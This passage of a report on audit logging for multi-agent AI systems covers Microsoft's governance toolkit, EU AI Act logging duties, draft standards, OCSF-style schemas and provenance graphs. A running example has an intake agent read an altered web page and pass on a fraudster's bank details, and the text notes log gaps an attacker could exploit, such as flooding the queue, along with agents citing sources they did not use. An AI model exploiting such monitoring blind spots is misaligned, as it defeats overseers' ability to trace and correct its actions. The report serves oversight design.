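Not every product that follows the specification has to provide this protection. Microsoft defines three levels of conformance and requires the hash chain only at the third, so a buyer should ask which level a product meets.

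### When the queue fills up

The toolkit queues governance events and sends them to storage in batches. By default the queue holds 1,024 events. When it is full, the toolkit discards the oldest event to make room for the newest, and keeps a count of discarded events.

After five failed exports in a row, the toolkit stops trying to export events for 60 seconds. If a busy company's agents produced 50 events a second, 3,000 would arrive during that minute, and at least 1,976 would never reach storage, even if the queue began empty. At 10,000 events a second, the rate Microsoft requires the toolkit to handle, a stalled queue would fill in about a tenth of a second.

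Discarding the oldest events suits a live dashboard, which shows the latest state, but it can hinder an investigation because the cause of an incident is usually logged before its consequences. In the supplier case, the first event discarded would be the visit to the altered web page. Microsoft lists this policy among its defences against an attacker who floods the log to hide something. The policy does stop the flood from exhausting memory, but if events arrive faster than they are exported, it also discards the ones the attacker wanted to hide.

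Even so, an overseer who sees that the toolkit dropped 1,976 events knows that the log is incomplete, which is far better than having an unexplained gap. But the count doesn't identify the agents or actions involved. The hash chain wouldn't reveal the loss if a central collector links entries only as they arrive.

Microsoft deliberately chose not to let recording hold up an agent. If writing an entry fails, the storage code has to handle the error itself, and the action goes ahead. An error in the policy engine, by contrast, blocks the action. Letting agents continue is sensible when they are summarising meetings, but a company might reasonably prefer an agent to wait until the log is working before it changes bank details.

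### Decision inputs and file changes

Other components of the toolkit record more than its basic entry does. One reconstructs a "decision bill of materials", a list of what went into a governance decision. The list can include the goal that led to an action and the chain of delegations behind it. Investigators can also see each item's source and whether the software observed or inferred it.

The delegation chain and the goal are optional, however. The component calculates a completeness score from five required items: the agent's identity, its trust score, the policy rules, the type of action and the outcome. A reconstruction that includes all five gets a score of 1.0, even if it has no trace of the request to telephone. By default, the component also searches only the audit log entries from five seconds before the decision to five seconds after it. If the fraudulent note dates from 3 March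 and the payment from 24 March, the search will not find the note.

The toolkit's hypervisor, which manages agents' sessions, comes closer to covering the events that the twelve kinds leave out. It has event types for writing a file and for handing a step of a job to another agent, and each event can point to the event that caused it. For every change to a file in the session's virtual file system, it records the path, the agent, and hashes of the old and new content.

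If the intake agent kept its notes in such a file, an investigator could see when it changed them and check whether a surviving copy was the version from 3 March. If no copy survived, the hash wouldn't reveal the account number. The record doesn't cover databases or files outside the virtual file system. An investigator could learn much more from these components together than from the common entry, but would have to know that they exist and whether the company had turned them on.

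### What the EU AI Act requires

The most detailed legal duty to keep automatic logs of AI comes from the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially
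- helping the provider, which developed the system, to monitor it after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation

The article specifies log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. The Act doesn't mention memory writes or handoffs, and it doesn't require a hash chain.

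These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

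Once the duties apply, both providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the software company MintMCP. The toolkit deletes entries after 90 days by default, so a company with a high-risk system would have to change the setting. Under the default setting, the supplier case's entries for 3 March would expire on 1 June and those for 24 March on 22 June. During the three weeks between, the log would contain the payment but nothing from the day the agent saved the note. Microsoft keeps the hashes of deleted entries so that the chain stays linked, so an auditor can confirm that an entry existed but can't read it.

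The amending law also lets the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to retain data the Office needs to assess compliance. Such an order could save an existing log from deletion, but it couldn't recover a message that nobody had recorded.

### Standards that would fill in the details

The EU expects technical standards to turn the Act's general wording into specific requirements. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. But Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

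CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard for logs, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. It defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, so by that definition a hash chain alone would not establish a log's integrity. If a harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

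The draft's definition of an event is broader than anything in Microsoft's specification, because it includes an expected change that doesn't occur. The telephone call that the payments agent never made would qualify. But to log it, the software would need the information that a call was expected, which was in the handoff.

Other parts of the draft are less helpful to the supplier's investigator. The provider decides how much traceability is appropriate for the system's intended purpose. The draft also defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only when it can lead to one of those. A company that lost money to a fraudster might not meet this definition, so the provider might have no reason to log the events that would explain the loss.

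The European draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international draft had reached the final-draft stage, and it was still listed at that stage in September. Its information model could eventually give different vendors' logs a common structure, although it covers AI systems in general, not agents specifically.

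In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with identity. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) describes two steps it took early in the year. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. It also released a concept paper on how existing identity and authorisation methods could apply to agents, with comments due by 2 April. This work could help an investigator establish who authorised an action, but neither step sets requirements for what an agent's log must contain.

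### The supplier case under a legal duty

The EU's logging duty probably wouldn't cover the supplier agents, since maintaining a list of bank accounts isn't among the Act's high-risk uses. If it did, and the company logged every tool call, policy decision, error and software version in a hash chain and kept the chain for a year, the company would have a good case that it had met Article 12. The log would still leave the investigator with several gaps.

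| Question | Answer in the log? |
|---|---|
| Which versions of the agents were running? | yes |
| Did either agent call a forbidden tool? | yes, for calls that the adapter observed |
| When did `update_supplier.py` start? | yes |
| Did intake ask payments to telephone first? | no |
| Which account number did the script write? | no |
| Where did that number come from? | no |

The first three questions concern whether the system worked as designed, and the last three concern why a particular payment went wrong. The European draft standard addresses the first group. It calls for a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A record can meet that need and still not show an investigator why the payment went wrong.

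*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates compliance evidence, which shows that an organisation followed a process, from governance evidence, which lets someone reconstruct the decision and judge whether the process was adequate. For example, a fraud system might give a transaction a risk score of 0.72 and let it pass because the threshold for review is 0.75. A log with both numbers shows that the system applied its rule correctly, but not whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of transaction.

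Solozobov argues that agents make such evidence harder to collect because they spread each decision and its records across several agents and services. Of six properties that a good decision record should have, systems with fixed rules supply five by design, while agents fully supply none. These scores come from Solozobov's analysis rather than an experiment, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a measurement of real logs.

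Automated compliance checks can make the gap harder to notice. The basic mode in Microsoft's *Compliance Verification* confirms that ten control modules are present and then issues a signed certificate with a grade. A stricter mode also inspects the running configuration, including where audit records go, but a correctly configured destination can still receive no records about memory. The toolkit's compliance reports count a control as met unless a recorded violation refers to it, so they would show a company as meeting every control if its log missed every violation. The default controls for the AI Act cover risk management and transparency, but not Article 12.

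A strict regulator could find that the company's log fails Article 12 because it omits the safety instruction. The article requires logging events relevant to identifying risky situations, and an agent ignoring a safety instruction is arguably such a situation. The AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* also goes beyond a list of permitted calls, recommending that logs record what an agent requested, what actually happened, and which model and policy version were active.

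The provider can settle much of this in advance when it states the system's purpose. If the documentation says that agents update bank details only after confirming them by telephone, nobody can verify that the system stayed within its purpose without a record of the call. The law would then require the log to include the request to telephone and whether the payments agent acted on it.

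## Designs that keep the missing context

In the AutoGen version of the supplier example, the adapter received the intake agent's whole message, including the request to telephone first, but wrote a record with no field for that request. The company could have kept the request by storing that message. Other gaps need different fixes, because the information never reached the adapter or arrived in a form that no rule could use.

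### Keeping the native record

The simplest design stores each native event unchanged and links it to its common record. One precedent is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events from different vendors' products. Agbabian's (2024) introduction to the schema describes two optional fields for this purpose, `raw_data` for the event as it arrived and `unmapped` for values that have no place in the schema. In an example from Splunk's *OCSF data conversion process*, a login message becomes a structured record with the user's name, the time and the network addresses, while two leftover values, `level` and `facility`, go into `unmapped`.

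OCSF also has fields for the original event's hash and size, according to Query's *Base Event*, so an investigator can check that a saved copy is genuine and complete. A development version, listed in lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, includes an object that describes the mapping used to translate a record. Such an object would resolve the earlier ambiguity about whether a stored token count includes cached tokens. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a telemetry design that similarly requires anything computed from the original records to be labeled with the method's version and the exact range of records used.

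Keeping the native events N alongside the common record C removes the loss from translation. Since the adapter makes C from N alone,

I(Q; C, N) = I(Q; N).

This helps an investigator who can open the native record, but not a rule that reads only the common fields. It also can't recover the note that the AutoGen agent's own code saved, because the adapter had no native event to keep. Links to native records, such as HarnessAudit's links to a file and line in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), would stop working if the company deleted the native logs.

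### Separate types for memory, handoffs and code

Typed events help both rules and investigators because they give each kind of action its own name and fields. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection, uses traces with separate types for agent activity, model calls, tool calls, memory, delegation and safety-check decisions. In the earlier entropy calculation, separate types for memory writes and code runs would restore all 0.89 bits that the translation removed, if every adapter classified its events correctly.

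A type can also require certain fields. The failures in the supplier example suggest a minimum set for each.

| Event | Fields that an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Memory write | store, record, operation, source of the content, who can read it, expiry date |
| Handoff | sender, recipient, task, conditions, authority, whether the recipient accepted |
| Code run | the exact code, the files it read, its result, whether the policy check came before or after |

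Adapters can't always fill in required fields, so the schema needs a way to mark a value as missing. In OCSF, every field with a fixed list of values includes "Unknown" and "Other". An adapter records "Unknown" when the source didn't supply a value and "Other" when the source supplied one that isn't on the list. If it records "Other", it must also copy the source's label into a text field. Under this rule, the CrewAI instrumentation that couldn't find a memory's scope would have recorded "Unknown" instead of, wrongly, `agent`.

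Some actions need more than one event in the log. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an agent sends a request to create a support ticket, the ticket service creates ticket 8421, and the agent's process crashes before it records the result. A log with one entry per finished call would omit the ticket. If the log has separate entries for sending the request and receiving the result, an investigator will find a request without a result and know to check the ticket service.

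Reusing an existing type can be misleading. In OCSF, the "Memory Activity" type covers a program's use of the computer's working memory, and the "Agent" object describes a security sensor. A developer who put the intake agent's note under "Memory Activity" could produce a valid record that a security analyst would misread.

### A small core with extensions

Frameworks differ too much for one list of fields to suit them all. A schema can instead have a shared core for what every adapter supplies, such as the actor, the action and the time, and extensions for the rest. A LangGraph extension might record which node ran and how the application's state changed, and a smolagents extension might record the program the agent wrote.

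OCSF lets users add context to events through profiles and extensions. A profile is a named group of fields that can be added to many types of event, so an analyst can search for every event that uses the profile, whatever its type. An extension can add new fields and types, and has its own version number. The project can later move successful additions into the core. AWS reported that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile for AI operations that covers token use and the roles in a conversation, and that older records remained compatible.

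*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) takes the same approach to delegation and proposes attaching the chain of delegated authority to existing traces instead of creating a new monitoring system. If both supplier agents supported it, an overseer could see whose authority the payments agent was using when it ran the script.

Extensions have the same portability problem as the framework-specific fields in Microsoft's contract. If only the company's OpenAI adapter records a handoff's conditions, a rule that requires a telephone call won't work for the AutoGen version until the AutoGen adapter records them too, preferably in the same core field.

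### Coverage statements

A coverage statement is an adapter's list of the kinds of native event it can and cannot observe. It addresses the most misleading kind of blank, where an overseer takes "not observed" to mean "did not happen". The AutoGen adapter in the supplier example might have this coverage statement:

| Kind of event | Can the adapter observe it? |
|---|---|
| Direct messages between agents, including tool calls | yes, before delivery |
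| Notes saved through a tool | yes, as tool calls |
| Notes saved by the agent's own code | no |
| A script's actions while it runs | no |

If software can read the statement, a dashboard can show "not observed" instead of zero for this agent's memory writes. This would prevent a misleading comparison between the two intake agents.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* is a close precedent. Its formal description of an instrumented system lists the programs that produce records, their schemas, known blind spots, how context travels between services, and possible clock errors. It also acknowledges that neither signatures nor hash-linked logs can reveal events that the instrumentation never observed.

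Coverage is easy to overestimate without the right denominator. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) studies a system in which agents can propose that a task is finished but a separate verifier must accept it. Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) succeeded. But Nguyen and Tran could not calculate what share of all tasks had gone through verification, and only 17 events came from production. They therefore included a table of claims that their evidence did and did not support, much like a coverage statement.

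Because a coverage statement is fixed, it can't show whether the intake agent saved a note on a particular day. An adapter could add information about individual runs by also reporting when a hook was off or how many events it dropped. Someone still has to find the blind spots and update the list when the framework changes. A public list might also help an attacker choose a route, so a company may want to restrict who can read the details.

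### Provenance graphs

Even a complete list of events can leave an investigator guessing how they are connected. Provenance is a record of where something came from and what influenced it. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes provenance as a graph with three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a note or a supplier's record.
- An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as an agent's turn or a script run.
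- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

The supplier example then becomes the following graph, in which each row is one link.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| intake's turn | `used` | altered web page |
| note | `wasGeneratedBy` | intake's turn |
| note | `wasDerivedFrom` | altered web page |
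| handoff message | `wasGeneratedBy` | intake's turn |
| handoff message | `wasDerivedFrom` | altered web page |
| script run | `used` | handoff message |
| new supplier record | `wasGeneratedBy` | script run |
| new supplier record | `wasDerivedFrom` | handoff message |
| intake's turn | `wasAssociatedWith` | intake agent |
| script run | `wasAssociatedWith` | payments agent |
| payments agent | `actedOnBehalfOf` | intake agent |
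| intake agent | `actedOnBehalfOf` | employee |

If the graph keeps the content of its entities, an investigator can answer the three questions that the legally compliant log left open. The new supplier record contains the account number that the script wrote. The investigator can follow `wasDerivedFrom` backwards through the handoff message to the altered web page. The message contains the request to telephone first. The investigator can also work forwards from the page to find the note and anything that later agents derived from it.

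The graph has no activity for a telephone call. This is good evidence that the payments agent didn't make one, but only if the coverage statement shows that the adapter would have recorded it.

PROV also lets an activity refer to a plan, meaning steps that an agent intends to follow. The payments agent may never have adopted the request to telephone, so recording the request as that agent's plan could misstate what it intended. Keeping the request in the handoff message avoids this error.

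### How reliable are the links?

Software can log many `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links directly, but derivation is harder to establish. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint, but the finished picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an intake agent might read twenty pages and take the account number from only one.

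Wang and colleagues therefore recommend labelling each link by whether the software recorded it during the run, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it, for example by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest evidence, since an agent can cite a page it didn't use.

More detailed logging can't show that one thing caused another. To test whether the handoff message determined the account number, an investigator could rerun the payments agent with a different number in the message and see whether the script wrote the new one. Wang and colleagues suggest funding the ability to replay runs, and people to judge whether evidence supports a claim, before paying to log every token.

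### PROV-AGENT's 3D-printing demonstration

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with node types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses, and connects them to ordinary steps in the same job. A developer marks each MCP tool with one line of code, and the software records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model captures each prompt and response.

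Souza and colleagues demonstrated their design on a simulated version of a metal 3D-printing job at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses what to do next. Each decision influences the next layer, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. They described five queries a user could run on the graph, including ones that find the prompt behind a surprising decision or the later layers it affected.

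The demonstration shows that one graph can connect a model's output to its physical inputs and consequences. But Souza and colleagues didn't measure how many links the software missed, how much it slowed the job, or whether it helped investigators find errors faster. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was also still under development. A developer who forgot to mark a tool would leave a gap in the graph, as a missing hook does in a log.

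### AgentTrace's three surfaces

AgentTrace, by AlSayyad and colleagues, records an agent from three sides, which they call surfaces.

| Surface | What it records |
|---|---|
| Operational | calls to the agent's own methods, with summaries of arguments and results, timing and errors |
| Cognitive | prompts, replies, and any reasoning or plans that the model writes out |
| Contextual | exchanges with websites, databases, caches, vector stores and files |

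All three surfaces share a common set of fields, including a timestamp and the trace and span IDs, so an investigator can read them together. The contextual surface is the most useful for memory writes that bypass tools. AgentTrace modifies common database and web libraries while the program runs, so it could record a note that the agent's own code saved to a database. It would miss a note saved through any other library unless a developer added a record by hand.

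AgentTrace logs reasoning separately, on the cognitive surface, only when it finds markers around that reasoning in the model's output. It also removes the marked reasoning from the answer before passing it on, so the monitoring can change what the rest of the program receives. Written reasoning can be as incomplete as the stated purpose of a handoff, but it is still worth recording at the time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators generally can't reconstruct an agent's reasoning later from its saved state.

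AlSayyad and colleagues built AgentTrace as a Python package but reported no experiments. They call its overhead minimal without measuring it, and they didn't test how many memory writes, handoffs or code actions it catches. Their paper is good evidence that developers can combine the three surfaces, but it doesn't show how complete the resulting record is.

### A paired-run test for adapters

A company can look for these gaps before an incident by running pairs of tasks that differ in one fact an overseer cares about. This test is a proposal that turns the earlier definition of loss into a procedure:

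1. Choose a question, such as whether intake asked payments to telephone first.
2. Write two versions of a task that differ only in the answer. Replace the model with a program that returns prepared replies, so that nothing else changes.
3. Run both versions through the real framework and adapter.
4. Run one version again, and ignore anything that differs between its two records, such as times and random identifiers.
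5. Compare what remains of the two versions' records.

If the records match, the adapter has lost the answer. If they differ, someone who doesn't know which version produced which record should check whether the difference reveals the answer. A person guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of identifying all ten pairs correctly.

The default fields in Microsoft's adapter contract lead to these predictions for the supplier example.

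| Version A | Version B | Predicted common records |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen agent's own code saves the note | it saves nothing | same |
| intake asks payments to telephone first | intake hands over without the request | same |
| `update_supplier.py` writes the real account number | the same file writes the fraudster's number | same |
| payments runs the script | payments runs nothing | different |

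The last pair is a control. If its records also matched, the adapter might not be working at all.

The closest published work is *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which tests whether telemetry is enough to find where a failure began. It produces six versions of one complete record of a run. Some hide the content or leave out tool results, and two imitate OpenTelemetry and OpenInference records. Because the run stays the same, any difference in diagnosis must come from the record.

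*TelemetrySuffBench* therefore varies the record while keeping the run fixed, unlike the paired-run test, which uses one adapter on different runs. Because the benchmark starts from a complete record, it isolates the effect of a schema well but can't reveal events that a real hook would miss. It also uses the same fields for its OpenTelemetry and OpenInference versions, so it can't show which convention is better.

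Paired runs test only the facts that someone thought to vary, and one successful pair doesn't prove that an adapter will preserve the answer in every situation. Failures are more conclusive, and a company could add each one to the adapter's coverage statement.

### The costs of fuller records

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose a company's agents produce a million events a day, and each common record takes 1 kilobyte while each native record takes 20. Over six months, the common records would take up about 183 gigabytes and the native records about 3.7 terabytes.

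Companies can save money by keeping less detail for less risky work. Solozobov describes three levels: lightweight records with only the required fields, sampled records with some of the context, and full records. Nguyen and Tran reserve their most demanding checks for high-risk or ambiguous tasks. But risk isn't always obvious at the time, as when the intake agent visited the altered web page on 3 March. A company could keep full records of everything for 30 days, then thin out those that no high-risk action had used.

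Recording can also slow an agent down. If each of the 201 calls in the customer-balance example had to wait 5 milliseconds for storage to confirm the record, the job would take about one second longer. AgentTrace avoids most of this delay by sending records in batches in the background, but a crash could then lose the most recent records.

More detail can also overwhelm the people who read it. A typical run of one database agent in *When Agentic Executions Fail* produced 64 spans. At 1,000 runs a day, a person who spent five seconds on each span would need about 89 hours to read one day's output. OCSF reduces this problem by gathering important values, such as user names and network addresses, in a list of "observables". An equivalent list for agents could include account numbers, so an investigator could search for the fraudster's number without knowing which field held it.

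### Full evidence and data minimisation

Fuller records also expose more personal data and secrets. Investigators want more data kept, which conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

A company can ease the conflict by keeping two versions of each record. Dashboards would receive one that keeps event types and links but hides content, like one of the versions in *TelemetrySuffBench*. Dashboard users could then see that the new supplier record came from a web page, but could not read the account number. The native record would go into a restricted store, which an investigator could open only with a second person's approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends deciding on access, retention and redaction together with the identifiers that join records, since redaction can otherwise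 break the links.

The restricted store would still hold sensitive data, and a thief or a curious employee might get in. Passwords and access tokens should not be stored there, because an investigator rarely needs their values. If a customer has the right to have personal data deleted, the company can delete the native record and keep only its hash, as Microsoft's toolkit does with expired log entries. But the company then loses the evidence in that record.

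### The case for a small schema

Keeping the schema small avoids many of these problems. With ten frameworks, a schema of five fields needs at most 50 mappings, while one of 30 fields needs up to 300. Each mapping can be wrong, and developers have to maintain it as the framework changes. A small schema also leaves less data for an intruder to steal.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes applications as graphs with only four kinds of node: agents, tools, data sources, and checkpoints where a person must respond. It lets developers treat memory as part of an agent's internal configuration. This suits the paper's aim, which is to specify what an application may do, and enforce it, without depending on one framework. The graph doesn't show the intake agent's notes if they are private, but if they go into a store that other agents use, a developer can represent the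 store as a data source and write rules about who may read it.

Small schemas work well for enforcing a known set of rules, especially when the native records remain available for investigations. But investigators can open those records only after an action, so a small schema works badly when a rule needs a missing detail beforehand. A company could start with a small schema, run paired tests on its most serious risks, and add a field to the core whenever a failed test shows that a rule needs it. In the supplier case, the first addition would be a field for the conditions attached to a handoff, so that a rule could check them before `update_supplier.py` ran.
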